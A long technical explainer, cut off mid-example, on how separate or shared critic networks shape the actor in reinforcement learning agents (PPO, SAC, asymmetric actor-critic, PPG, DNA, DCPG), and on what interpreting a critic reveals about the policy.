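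A change to the training procedure worked better. The program now switches at random between choosing its move from the search, as usual, and choosing it from the value-based policy. The value head therefore directly affects which moves the agent plays, and the resulting games are used for training. In tic-tac-toe this cut the divergence by about half. Combined with extra training on mirrored and rotated positions where the value was inconsistent, it lowered the average on the difficult four-by-four positions from 1.41 to 0.33. Neither change altered the network's shared trunk or its two heads.

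## How does a separate critic still influence the policy?

When the actor and critic are separate networks, the value loss can't change any weight in the actor. Garcin and colleagues point out that in PPO this leaves the advantage estimate as the only link between them. The estimate also affects what experience the agent collects next, because it is used to update the policy, and a changed policy visits different states.

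This link is narrow, but it can matter a lot. In a 2026 experiment with a simulated walking robot, changing only the critic roughly doubled the agent's score on new terrain. The link carries no features, though, so reading a separate critic supports weaker conclusions about the actor than reading a shared trunk.

### Why designers separate the networks, and why they hesitate

One reason to separate the networks is that the value and policy gradients can interfere with each other in a shared trunk. In the corridor example, the value gradient at its head had size 4 and the policy gradient had size 2. If both reached the same trunk weight at full size but with opposite signs, the weight would move in the direction that helps the critic and hurts the actor. A designer can shrink the value coefficient, but Cobbe and colleagues argue that some risk remains at any setting.

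The other reason is that the same data can be reused more to train the critic than the actor, and a shared trunk makes it hard to train them for different numbers of passes. Cobbe and colleagues found that three passes over the data (epochs) worked best for PPO with a shared trunk. When they trained the policy network separately from the critic and varied only the policy's epochs, one epoch was almost always best or close to it. They concluded that the extra epochs help PPO mainly by improving the critic's training. This makes sense because the policy loss is reliable only near the policy that collected the batch, while the value loss is ordinary regression toward fixed targets.

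The main argument against separation is that the policy loss is a poor way to train a vision system. For a softmax policy, the expected gradient on the logit of action $a$ is $\pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)$. If every action in a state is equally good, all the advantages are zero and the gradient estimate is only noise. This can last for many frames when an agent is in the middle of a jump. The value prediction usually still has some error in those frames, so the value loss can train a shared trunk to recognize objects. A second network also uses more memory and computing time.

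### Go and simulated robots

In an early comparison, a shared network played better Go than separate ones. AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, had separate policy and value networks, and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, combined them. For the 2017 AlphaGo Zero paper, DeepMind researchers trained both designs on the same fixed set of games and then combined each with the program's search. The shared network was slightly worse at predicting professional players' moves, but it predicted the winner more accurately and played about 600 Elo points better, a gap that gives the stronger player an expected score of about 97 percent. The researchers attributed part of the gain to faster computation and more of it to features that had to help predict both moves and winners.

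That result is weak evidence about PPO, which doesn't use search. AlphaGo Zero, like AlphaZero, trained its policy head on search results. This gave the policy a detailed target in every position, and better values directly improved the search.

In the largest comparison for agents like PPO, by contrast, separate networks appeared better than shared ones on four of five simulated robot tasks. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents for *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, randomly varying more than 50 design choices within groups of related choices. They judged each option by the 95th percentile of its scores, which approximates what an engineer would get after tuning the other choices in that group.

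Andrychowicz and colleagues also found that the two networks need different sizes. Widening the critic never seemed to hurt, but a policy network could easily be too wide. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the best results came from 16 to 32 units per layer in the policy and 256 in the critic. This matters for critic readings because a 16-unit policy layer can carry at most 16 independent directions, so most of the directions available in a 256-unit critic layer can't have separate counterparts in it.

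The policy networks for these robots receive a short list of joint angles and speeds, so they don't have to learn to process images. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that this is why sharing often matters little in such tasks but a lot in Procgen, where the input is an image.

### Does plain separation work on Procgen?

The evidence conflicts on whether PPO learns better with shared or separate networks. Cobbe and colleagues compared the two on Procgen, and the separate version learned so poorly that they called sharing critical. Garcin and colleagues found that separate PPO scored higher than shared PPO on both training and new levels. Neither of these separate agents trained its policy network on an extra prediction task.

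| | Cobbe and colleagues | Garcin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Separate PPO compared with shared | worse | better |
| Training steps | 100 million | 25 million |
| Training levels | not stated | 200, easy setting |
| Steps collected per update | 65,536 | 16,384 |
| Epochs with a shared trunk | 3 | 3 |
| Epochs with separate networks | not stated | 1 for the actor, 9 for the critic |

The number of updates doesn't explain the difference. Both setups work out to about 1,526 rounds of data collection. In Garcin and colleagues' experiments, the separate actor took about 12,200 gradient steps, a third as many as the shared network, while its critic took about 110,000. Network size doesn't explain the difference either, since the separate agent still beat a shared one with four times as many parameters.

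The most obvious possible cause is the number of epochs. If Cobbe and colleagues kept three epochs for both separate networks, they trained the actor more than it needed and the critic less than it could use. A better-trained critic gives less noisy advantage estimates, which might be enough for the policy network to learn good visual features by itself. Cobbe and colleagues don't report results for an agent with a heavily trained separate critic but without value distillation into the policy.

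There is some evidence against this explanation. Cobbe and colleagues judged from their other experiments that, on Procgen, sharing features matters more than making the critic more accurate. The difficulty and number of levels may also have differed between the studies. A direct test would vary the actor's and critic's epochs separately in both settings, and neither group published one.

Later papers have sometimes made this disagreement less clear. Garcin and colleagues cite the phasic policy gradient paper as evidence that full separation helps, but the agent that did well in that paper also used value distillation. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) uses separate actor and critic networks to help its agent generalize, but also trains the policy network to predict advantages.

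Garcin and colleagues showed that an actor can learn to play these games from images without any gradient from a value loss, so its visual features don't have to come from predicting value.

### What passes from the critic to the actor

The advantage estimate contains the critic's prediction for the present state and its predictions for later ones. They affect the actor differently.

The prediction for the present state is a baseline, a number that the algorithm subtracts whichever action the agent took. Call it $b(s)$. Its expected contribution to the policy gradient is

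$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The sum is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1. If the critic overrates the current state by 2, every action's estimate falls by 2, and the average policy update stays the same.

Predictions for later states don't cancel in this way, because which states come later depends on the action. Suppose jumping leads to a state that the critic overrates by $e$, while all its other predictions are right. The error enters the first temporal-difference error as $+\gamma e$, since the overrated state is where that step ends. It enters the next one as $-e$, since that step starts there, and GAE multiplies this second term by $\gamma\lambda$. The advantage estimate for jumping therefore changes by

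$$\gamma e - \gamma\lambda e = \gamma(1-\lambda)\,e.$$

With $e = 2$, $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the estimated advantage of jumping is about 0.1 too high. With $\lambda = 0$, it is about 2 too high, nearly the critic's full error, and with $\lambda = 1$ the error disappears.

Errors that cover a whole region are more serious. Suppose the critic overrates every state beyond a door by 2 but rates the agent's side correctly. The contributions from all the later states form a geometric series, and if the episode goes on for a long time beyond the door, they add up to

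$$\frac{\gamma(1-\lambda)}{1-\gamma\lambda}\,e = \frac{0.04995}{0.05095} \times 2 \approx 1.96.$$

Going through the door gets almost the full error as a bonus. If the critic also overrated the agent's side by 2, the two errors would nearly cancel, leaving −0.04. They don't cancel for an action that ends the episode, because no later state follows it. Its estimate falls by the full 2, so a critic that is too optimistic everywhere discourages the agent from finishing.

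A misreading that lasts one frame, however, has little effect. In Hilton and colleagues' CoinRun agent, the crouching figure that activated the buzzsaw feature lowered the predicted chance of success by 9 percentage points for a single step. During training, an error like this would lower the advantage estimate of the preceding action by only about 0.45 percentage points.

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, derive the general formula for the difference between the GAE estimates that two critics produce, including a term that the simple cases above leave out. When a recording stops before the episode does, the algorithm uses the critic's prediction for the last state in place of the missing rewards. An error $e$ in that prediction contributes $\gamma(\gamma\lambda)^{n-1}e$ to the estimate $n$ steps earlier. With $\lambda = 1$ and recordings of 256 steps,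 77 percent of the error still reaches the estimate for the first step. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 therefore removes the critic's bias only when the recording reaches the end of the episode.

A separate critic only helps determine whether an action becomes more or less likely and by how much. The actor's own weights determine which of its features change as a result.

A separate critic influences the actor only through the values it outputs. If a lookup table replaced the critic and returned exactly the same values throughout training, the actor would end up with exactly the same weights, given the same random seeds, even though a table has no features. This wouldn't work with a shared trunk, because removing the critic's gradients would also change the actor's features.

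A reading of a separate critic shows which observations predict reward under the current policy. This helps in forming hypotheses about the actor, since a hazard that lowers the return is often worth avoiding, but it doesn't establish that the actor even encodes the same feature. Estimates from a long series of earlier critics also shaped the policy, and a researcher usually has only the last critic. If that critic overrates some region, the actor may never have received a bonus for going there.

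### A baseline can matter even if its average effect is zero

The baseline argument holds only on average, and an agent learns from particular samples. Liu and colleagues show how much the difference can matter when an agent uses one critic for many levels.

In the paper's smallest example, an agent chooses between two actions without knowing which of two environments it is in. The first and second actions give rewards of 1 and 0.9 in the easy environment and 0.2 and 0 in the hard one, so the first is better in both. A critic that can't tell the environments apart learns their average value, which approaches 0.6 as the policy improves. The update then reinforces the worse action in the easy environment, where its advantage is $0.9 - 0.6 = +0.3$, and discourages the better action in the hard environment, where its advantage is $0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4$.

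Over many samples these mistakes average out. If both versions start from the same policy, the expected update is the same whether or not the critic has information about the environment. But each update changes the policy that collects the next sample, so the two policies diverge. Liu and colleagues prove that in their simplified setting both versions eventually reach the best policy. Along the way, though, the version with the uninformed critic keeps making some updates that worsen the policy, and a real training run has a limited number of samples.

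Their remedy is to give the critic, but not the actor, an arbitrary number identifying the level. They tested it on BipedalWalker, in which a two-legged robot crosses generated terrain, using 100 terrains as training levels and 100 new ones for testing. The actor and critic had separate trunks. With an ordinary critic, the agent's average return on new terrain was 90.7. A critic that rescaled its features for each training terrain raised this to 155.6, and one with a separate value head for each terrain raised it to 190.4. Making the ordinary critic about five times larger didn't help.

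This is strong evidence that the narrow link between critic and actor matters, because the actor's network and inputs were the same in every version. The critic's extra information could affect the actor only through advantage estimates and the experience that followed from them. Liu and colleagues also report that, on Procgen, a critic with one head per level improved returns on unseen levels by an average of 40.8 percent. But the actor and critic shared a trunk in that experiment, so the new value heads may also have improved the actor's features.

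In another BipedalWalker test, Liu and colleagues gave the terrain number to the actor as well as the critic, and returns collapsed on both the training terrains and the new ones. Giving the number to the critic had helped it train the actor, but giving it to the actor too made the actor worse. Examining the successful critic would show that its predictions depend on terrain identity, even though the successful actor never received the terrain number.

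### Critics that the actor climbs directly

Soft actor-critic (SAC), whose critic estimates $Q(s,a)$ instead of $V(s)$, gives the critic a more direct influence. Training adjusts the actor to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - Q(s,a)\right].$$

The first term favors varied actions and the second favors actions with high $Q$. For a robot with continuous controls, the algorithm calculates how $Q$ would change if each control moved slightly, and uses the result to adjust the actor. If the robot has six motors, the actor receives six numbers per sampled action instead of one. These numbers give the slope of the critic's output, but still contain none of the critic's features.

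Recorded rewards train the critic and affect this loss only through $Q$. If the critic ranks the actions incorrectly, it can therefore push the actor in the wrong direction without the correction that later rewards provide in GAE.

Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) show in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* how much a policy can depend on a separate critic. They used SAC agents whose actor and critics shared no parameters, and shrank the actor's two hidden layers from 256 units each to as few as 8. Scores fell, and the critics began to underestimate values. SAC normally trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates to avoid overestimating values. Using the mean or the higher estimate instead often restored much of the lost performance, and on some tasks the small actor then did better than the full-sized one did with the standard rule.

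Reading $Q$ across several actions therefore gives better evidence about the policy than reading $V$, at least in states similar to the training data. If $Q$ is clearly highest for braking, training has pushed the actor toward braking. This makes it more plausible that the actor selects for what the critic scores highly, but it doesn't show which features the actor uses to recognize when to brake. An actor with 8 units in its last hidden layer can represent far fewer features than a critic with 256.

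### Critics with information the actor lacks

Robotics researchers often train policies in simulation, where they can read the exact position of every object and the friction of every surface. A real robot may have only a camera. Because the robot uses only the actor after training, engineers can give the simulator's extra information to the critic alone. This method is called asymmetric actor-critic.

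*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) notes that the original asymmetric actor-critic method, whose critic received only the simulator's state, gives a biased estimate of the value that the policy gradient needs. This is because the agent's expected reward also depends on what it remembers. Suppose one of two doors hides a reward of 10, and a lamp near the start shows which. An agent that looked at the lamp collects 10, while one that didn't has to guess and averages 5. When they reach the doors, the physical state is the same for both. If half of the agents look, a critic that receives only the physical state learns a value of 7.5 for all of them, so its predictions don't reflect the benefit of having looked.

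A critic that also receives the agent's history of observations can give the correct values, 10 and 5. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) extends this to other kinds of extra information. It proves that if the critic has the history, adding any signal that depends on the simulator's state leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. This is because the informed values, averaged over everything the actor can't observe, equal the ordinary value of the history. The result holds for exact values, but a learned critic can still be wrong.

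Giving the critic extra information can still make learning easier. Liu and colleagues describe a result from *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025), which analyzes critics that compute a weighted sum of given features. In that analysis, the extra information removes the part of the error bound that arises because different situations look the same to the agent.

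Such a critic can badly mislead someone who wants to understand the actor. For example, its value might drop from 8 to 3 when the floor becomes slippery, and friction might be the strongest feature a probe can find. But if slippery and dry floors produce the same camera images and the robot has no other sensors, the actor can't compute friction, so it must assign the same action probabilities on both floors until the robot starts to slide.

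If slippery floors tend to look shiny, the actor may learn to slow down on shiny floors. It would then be responding to shininess, so it would also slow down on a polished floor with plenty of grip. Before applying a finding from an asymmetric critic to the actor, a researcher needs to check whether the actor's observations contain the relevant information. Even if they do, the finding is only a hypothesis about the actor.

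### Sharing only the early layers

A designer can also share some layers and separate the rest. Nafi, Ali and Hsu (2024), in *Analyzing the Sensitivity to Policy-Value Decoupling in Deep Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, compared four versions of the IMPALA network, which has three blocks of five convolutional layers each. They trained each version on every Procgen game at the usual easy setting.

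| Version | Shared convolutional layers | Layers of each network's own | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | 15 | 0 | 3–4 |
| Late separation | 10 | 5 | 3–5 |
| Early separation | 5 | 10 | 3–5 |
| Full separation | 0 | 15 | 5–10 |

Late separation did best on new levels by the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the runs. Full separation had a slightly higher ordinary mean. Early separation did worse than late separation, even though it gave the actor and critic more layers of their own.

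Nafi and colleagues suggest that the actor's long branch in early separation benefits too little from the value loss. Their comparison can't confirm this, because the fully separate version also trained its two networks in turn and trained its policy network to predict advantages. They tried adding each of these changes to early separation on four games, and neither fixed it consistently. They didn't test plain separate PPO, so their study doesn't settle the dispute over it.

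The game Plunder was an exception. The player fires at enemy ships while a bar at the top of the screen counts down to the end of the episode. Only agents with fully separate networks learned to play it well. The bar is very useful for predicting future reward, and Nafi and colleagues suspect that shared layers made the policy focus on it too. They mapped the image regions that most affected each output. The policy's map covered the whole bar with late separation, but only the end of the bar and the enemy ships with full separation.

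A feature that the critic needs may have spread to the actor here and done harm. But the maps come from two moments in the game, and the fully separate policy also responded to the bar. Deleting the timer feature from the shared layers would have been a more convincing test. If the late-separation agent had then aimed better, that would have shown that the feature was interfering with its play.

In a partly separated network, the conclusions that a critic reading supports depend on the layer it comes from. With late separation, the actor and the critic can both use a feature from the first ten layers, and removing it there tests whether the actor depends on it, as in the buzzsaw experiment. Only the critic can use a feature that first appears in the critic's last five layers. The actor may compute something similar in its own last five layers, but a researcher would have to look for it there.

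## What does phasic policy gradient put into the policy network?

Phasic policy gradient (PPG) keeps the actor and critic in separate networks but adds a value head to the policy network. Cobbe and colleagues designed it so that learning to predict reward could improve the actor's features without the two objectives competing at every update. Because this training puts value information into the actor, anyone who looks for it there will probably find it, but finding it is poor evidence that the actor uses it.

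### One training cycle

Training alternates between a policy phase, in which the agent plays and improves, and an auxiliary phase, in which it stops playing and the policy network learns to predict value from stored experience. With the default settings, one cycle goes like this:

1. The current policy plays 256 steps in each of 256 copies of the game, or 65,536 steps in total. The algorithm uses GAE to compute an advantage estimate and a value target for every step.
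2. The policy network trains on PPO's clipped objective and entropy bonus, and the value network trains on its squared error. Each makes one pass over the data. The algorithm then adds the states and their value targets to a buffer.
3. After 32 rounds of steps 1 and 2, the buffer holds about 2.1 million states. The algorithm records the policy's action probabilities for all of them.
4. Both networks train on the whole buffer for six passes. The next cycle starts with an empty buffer.

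In step 4, the value network, with parameters $\theta_V$, continues to minimize its usual loss:

$$L^{\text{value}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\left(V_{\theta_V}(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\right)^2\right].$$

The policy network, with parameters $\theta_\pi$, minimizes a joint loss:

$$L^{\text{joint}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\left(V_{\theta_\pi}(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\right)^2\right] + \beta_{\text{clone}}\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\text{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s_t),\, \pi_{\theta_\pi}(\cdot \mid s_t)\right)\right].$$

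Here $V_{\theta_\pi}$ is the output of the auxiliary value head, a single linear layer applied to the same features as the policy head. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the action probabilities recorded at the start of the phase and the current ones. It penalizes the network for changing the policy while it learns to predict value. The auxiliary head is used only to train the trunk, and its predictions are never used to estimate advantages.

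The policy network takes most of its gradient steps in the auxiliary phase. In one cycle, it takes 256 steps on the policy objective and 3,072 on the joint loss, 12 times as many.

In the auxiliary phase, the policy network receives only value targets, one number per state, and has to learn its own features for predicting them. Cobbe and colleagues describe this as distilling features from the value function into the policy network, but no features pass from one network to the other. As with plain separate networks, the critic has an effect only through its outputs, which GAE uses to compute the targets. The two trunks learn the same task from the same data, so they may well develop similar features, but the algorithm doesn't require it. Someone who finds a feature in a PPG agent's value network still has to check whether the policy network has it too.

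### What the penalty leaves free

At the start of an auxiliary phase the old and current policies are identical, so the penalty and its gradient are zero. For small changes in the policy, the penalty grows roughly with the square of the change. If an agent has two equally likely actions, raising the probability of one from 50 to 55 percent gives a divergence of about 0.005, while raising it to 80 percent gives 0.22. Cobbe and colleagues scale rewards so that returns have a variance of about 1. With $\beta_{\text{clone}} = 1$, the change to 55 percent therefore adds as much to the loss as a value error of a tenth of a standard deviation. The policy can change a little, and it can change more in rare states because the penalty is averaged over the buffer.

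The penalty applies only to action probabilities. In Procgen, these depend on at most 14 directions of the last shared layer, so the auxiliary phase can change the features along all other directions without penalty.

The toy agent that chose between jumping and walking could start with a policy network that encodes only how near a wall is. An auxiliary phase could then add a feature for the number of steps left, with a weight of −3 in the auxiliary head and 0 in both action scores. The network would predict value better, and its action probabilities would stay the same. A probe would find the new feature easily, and the auxiliary head would depend heavily on it, but deleting it would not change the agent's actions.

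A later policy phase can start using such a feature. The average gradient on the weight that connects feature $i$ to the score of action $a$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[\pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)\,h_i(s)\right],$$

where $h_i(s)$ is the feature's activation. Suppose a buzzsaw detector is active, with $h_i = 1$, in a tenth of all states. In those states the agent jumps half the time, and jumping has an advantage of +1. The gradient on the weight from the detector to the jump score is then $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.05$, so the policy starts to use the detector. If the trunk had no such detector, the policy loss would have to build one from its own noisy gradients.

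Now suppose the steps-left feature varies around zero and is unrelated to whether jumping helps. The average gradient on its weight is zero, so only noise changes the weight. Policy training should therefore tend to make the policy use only the distilled features that help choose actions.

With a limited set of training levels, a useless feature can correlate with the right action by chance. If one level requires a jump with 40 steps left, the policy can learn to always jump at that point, which would fail in other levels. Garcin and colleagues argue that an actor doesn't need value information to act well, and that distilling this information into the actor can make its features more level-specific.

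### Experiments on Procgen

Cobbe and colleagues compared PPG with a highly tuned PPO that used a shared trunk. PPG learned faster in nearly every Procgen game. *DNA* (Aitchison and Sweetser, 2022) reports average normalized scores for these two agents, 0.75 for PPG and 0.58 for PPO.

Some of that lead may come from implementation details rather than value distillation. CleanRL's *Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG)*, the documentation for an independent implementation, lists several details of the original code that the PPG paper doesn't mention but that mattered for reproducing its results. For example, PPG initializes its weights differently from the original PPO code and rescales advantages over the whole batch instead of each minibatch. CleanRL's PPG scored higher than its PPO on all three games it tested, but each gap was smaller than the reported spread of PPG's scores: 35.2 against 33.2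 in StarPilot (spread of about 13), 10.3 against 9.5 in BossFight (about 2) and 27.3 against 22.2 in BigFish (about 8). These were short runs on easy levels, a setting the original experiments didn't cover.

Cobbe and colleagues also varied most of PPG's own settings:

| Setting | Default | What it controls | Result of varying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $E_\pi$ | 1 | policy network's passes over each new batch | one pass was almost always best or close to it |
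| $E_V$ | 1 | value network's passes over each new batch | extra passes here could replace the value network's auxiliary training, at a slight cost |
| $N_\pi$ | 32 | rounds of play before each auxiliary phase | low values hurt (tested from 2 to 32) |
| $E_{\text{aux}}$ | 6 | passes over the buffer in the auxiliary phase | gains leveled off at about six (tested from 1 to 9) |
| $\beta_{\text{clone}}$ | 1 | weight of the penalty on policy changes | no results reported |

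More auxiliary passes help, possibly because they give the policy network better features or because they make the separate critic more accurate, which reduces the noise in later advantage estimates. The experiment that varied $E_{\text{aux}}$ changed both the features and the critic's accuracy. Cobbe and colleagues think the features matter more in Procgen, although their tests of plain separate networks may have undertrained the critic.

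The result for $N_\pi$ is also ambiguous. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that frequent auxiliary phases do more damage because each one disrupts policy learning. But with $N_\pi = 2$, the buffer also holds only about 131,000 states instead of 2.1 million, all from two consecutive policies. If the other settings stay at their defaults, the total number of distillation steps is the same, so the policy network learns to predict value from much less varied data in each phase.

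Frequent phases also weaken the penalty, because each phase penalizes only changes from its own starting policy. The penalty grows with the square of a small change, so spreading the same drift over 16 phases reduces the total to about a sixteenth.

*PPG Reloaded* (Wang et al., 2023) tested these explanations across all 16 games and found that neither rare auxiliary phases nor heavy reuse of value data was essential. Frequent distillation with little reuse worked just as well, as long as training preserved the variety of the data and the strength of the policy penalty. The paper also showed that PPG could keep its high performance with about as much computation as PPO.

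Garcin and colleagues repeated part of this work and found that both scores and the value information in the policy's features rose only when distillation used large, varied batches. They attribute this to varied data favoring value information that holds across levels. A small batch covers fewer situations, so the network can fit the batch by memorizing them.

### PPG with one network

PPG's two networks need about twice as many parameters as a shared one, so Cobbe and colleagues tested a version with a single trunk and two heads. During the policy phase, a stop-gradient below the value head prevents the value loss from changing the trunk. They remove the stop-gradient during the auxiliary phase, so the value loss trains the trunk too. This version performed almost as well as the one with two networks.

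Phasic Policy Gradient raised the concern that the value head would be unable to learn properly during the policy phase, when it can adjust only its own final layer while the policy loss changes the features underneath. The head is effectively a linear probe on the policy's features, retrained after every round of play. Its success shows that those features retain enough value information between auxiliary phases for it to produce useful advantage estimates.

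This is stronger evidence that the information is present in the trunk than a probe result on a frozen agent would be, because the information persists while only the policy loss is changing the trunk. It doesn't show that the policy head uses the information, since the policy loss may leave unchanged many of the directions that the value head reads.

CleanRL's documentation describes a slightly different arrangement, with an auxiliary value head and a second, "detached" value head whose predictions are used to estimate advantages. It reports their errors separately. A researcher interpreting "the critic" of a PPG agent therefore has to check first which value head that term refers to in the code.

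### DNA and the value network's own predictions

DNA (dual network architecture) also uses two networks, but distills after every round of play and has no large buffer. Aitchison and Sweetser train the policy network's value head $V_\pi$ to match the output of the value network $V_V$, with the same kind of penalty on policy changes:

$$L^{D} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\left(V_\pi(s_t) - V_V(s_t)\right)^2\right] + \beta\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\text{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s_t),\, \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\right)\right].$$

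The value network's output can be a better target than PPG's because it is less noisy and more current. PPG's targets include the luck of particular episodes, while the value network always gives the same output for the same state. PPG's buffer also contains targets from the last 32 policies, so its auxiliary head learns something like an average of their values. DNA's head copies the current critic, including any mistakes, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation that either is right.

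Aitchison and Sweetser also found that, on three Atari games, the noise in the policy gradient from a single sample was about 220 times the signal, compared with 17.5 times for the value loss. This supports the argument that a vision system is easier to train by predicting value than with the policy loss alone.

But most of DNA's lead over basic PPO doesn't depend on distilling value information into the policy network. On a benchmark that combines five Atari games, DNA scored 252 and basic PPO with a single network scored 81. Removing distillation lowered DNA's score to 226, while using the same $\lambda$ for the advantage estimates and the value targets lowered it to 191.

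They also tried other distillation targets. Training the policy network to match a random projection into 16 numbers worked better than no distillation, as did training it to match the value predictions. Training it to reproduce the value network's features worked worse than no distillation. If this result holds up, an actor can benefit from learning to predict value without benefiting from copying the critic's features. But they ran each version only once on each of three games, so the evidence is only suggestive.

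DNA averaged 0.65 on Procgen, compared with 0.75 for PPG and 0.49 for Aitchison and Sweetser's own PPO. Aitchison and Sweetser had expected DNA to do worse than PPG because it has no large buffer covering many levels. That reasoning agrees with what Wang and colleagues found about varied data. However, DNA needs much less computation, since each state passes through a network 4 times in training, compared with 14 times in PPG. The DNA and PPO results come from one run per game.

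### DCPG and the delayed critic

Moon, Lee and Song introduced delayed-critic policy gradient (DCPG) in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. It has one shared trunk, a policy head and a value head. In the auxiliary phase, as in single-network PPG, the value head learns from a large buffer while a penalty holds the policy in place. In the policy phase, DCPG does the reverse. The policy learns while a second penalty keeps the value output $V_\theta$ close to $V_{\text{start}}$, the output the network gave when the phase began:

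$$C_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\left(V_{\text{start}}(s_t) - V_\theta(s_t)\right)^2\right].$$

The critic therefore lags behind the policy. Early in training, when the policy is improving quickly, the critic underestimates the value of the starting states because its estimates still reflect an earlier, weaker policy. The estimates catch up later in training.

Moon, Lee and Song wanted this lag because they had found that critics tend to memorize when they train on many levels. They measured this with stiffness, the cosine similarity between the value-loss gradients for two different states. When stiffness is high, an update that improves the prediction for one state usually improves it for others. In PPG's value network, stiffness fell as the number of training levels rose, and DCPG's critic was stiffer than PPG's.

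DCPG scored 24 percentage points above PPG on new Procgen levels, measured relative to PPO's score. The size of this lead is uncertain, because differences between implementations are large enough to cancel it. When Garcin and colleagues reimplemented both algorithms, their PPG scored about 10 percent higher than the original and their DCPG about 10 percent lower than reported.

A more informative experiment for critic readings used a version called Separate DCPG, which adds a value network, trained as in PPG, to supply all the advantage estimates. The delayed value head on the policy network only trains the trunk. On four games, this agent did better on new levels than PPG, although both used the same kind of critic for their advantages, so the improvement most likely came through the policy network's features.

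In Moon, Lee and Song's description, the main remaining difference between the two agents is the penalty that preserves the value outputs during the policy phase. PPG has no such penalty, so its policy loss can overwrite what the trunk learned in the auxiliary phase. If this overwriting is the cause, keeping value information in the trunk while the policy learns is itself useful. The penalty may also keep the trunk from changing too quickly, which would help whether or not the policy used the information.

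### Does the policy use what distillation adds?

Because the auxiliary phase penalizes policy changes, it barely changes the agent's behavior and can't do much to raise the score directly. Almost all of the gain in learning speed must therefore come from later policy phases, which start with a different trunk and a better-trained critic.

This is the best general argument that the policy takes up distilled features, and Separate DCPG strengthens it by making the critic a less likely explanation. The argument is still indirect, because predicting value might improve the trunk without the policy using anything specific to value. To predict reward from an image, a network has to locate the player, the enemies and the walls, and an actor needs those locations whether or not it represents how good the situation is.

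Other training targets, such as the random projection in DNA, seem to help in the same way. Moon, Lee and Song also trained DCPG's trunk to recognize which state follows from a given state and action, and which action led from one state to the next. This raised the average score on new levels from 184.5 to 202.2 percent of PPO's. Garcin and colleagues suggest that an actor benefits from learning information that holds across levels, and that it matters less whether that information concerns value.

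We also can't tell from a higher score which features the policy uses. A PPG agent might learn faster because its policy started using a buzzsaw detector, while a timer that the auxiliary head needed just as much had no effect on its actions. Cobbe and colleagues, Aitchison and Sweetser, and Moon, Lee and Song all judged distillation by the agents' scores, and none of them removed a distilled feature from the policy network to see whether the agent played differently.

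### Which value head should a researcher read?

The value heads in these agents predict similar quantities, but they differ in where their features come from and how current they are.

| Value head | Features it reads | When it trains | Can the policy head read those features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPG, separate value network | its own | every round and every auxiliary phase | no, though the policy network may have similar ones |
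| PPG, auxiliary head | policy network's | auxiliary phases only | yes |
| Single-network PPG | shared trunk's | every round, but trains the trunk only in auxiliary phases | yes |
| DNA, head on the policy network | policy network's | every round | yes |
| DCPG | shared trunk's | auxiliary phases only, with outputs held in place between them | yes |

In standard PPG, the separate value network better estimates how much reward the current policy will collect. It trains after every round and supplies the advantage estimates. It may still be less accurate than it could be, because by default it trains for only one pass over each new batch.

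*Syllabus* (2024), which presents software for choosing training tasks, reports a possible example. It combined PPG with prioritized level replay, which uses scores based on the critic's predictions to choose the levels an agent practices. This did worse than choosing levels at random with one value pass, and equally well with three. The suggested explanation is that one pass left the critic undertrained, which made the scores inaccurate.

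The auxiliary head is a better guide to what the policy network encodes. If an attribution traces its output to a feature in the last shared layer, the policy head receives that feature too. The limits of any shared trunk still apply. The auxiliary phase also trained the network to predict value while penalizing changes to its actions, so a strong response from the auxiliary head may reflect only what that phase added.

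The auxiliary head also goes out of date. No loss trains it between auxiliary phases, while the policy network takes 256 gradient steps that can change the features the head takes as input. The policy changes too, so even a head that predicted the old values perfectly would become inaccurate. The targets it learned from are on average about 16 rounds old just after an auxiliary phase and about 48 rounds old just before the next one.

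This can affect the finished agent. At the default settings, 100 million steps of training amount to 47 full cycles and about 21 further policy updates, so the final network's auxiliary head was last trained before those updates. A sudden change in its output on some state might come from the policy loss changing the trunk. The simplest precaution is to use a copy of the agent saved immediately after an auxiliary phase. If there isn't one, the researcher can freeze the trunk and retrain the head on fresh games, which makes it an ordinary probe of the policy's current features.

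## What do DAAC and IDAAC keep out of the policy network?

Phasic policy gradient improves the policy network by training it to predict value. Raileanu and Fergus argue nearly the opposite, that in games with many levels, learning to predict value makes the policy network learn information that doesn't hold on new levels. Their algorithms, DAAC and IDAAC, also give the policy network an extra prediction task, but this task should make it less likely to learn what distinguishes one training level from another. If they are right, the critic in such an agent relies on features that the policy doesn't need.

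### Two levels with the same first move

In the Procgen game Ninja, the agent makes its way to a goal on the right, avoids bombs and receives a reward of 10 on arrival. Raileanu and Fergus compare two levels whose opening frames show the same arrangement of agent, bombs and platform. Moving right is best in both. One level has a black background and takes a PPO agent 24 steps, while the other is blue and takes 50. With a discount factor of 0.999, the two opening frames have the values

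$$V_1 = 10 \times 0.999^{24} \approx 9.76, \qquad V_2 = 10 \times 0.999^{50} \approx 9.51.$$

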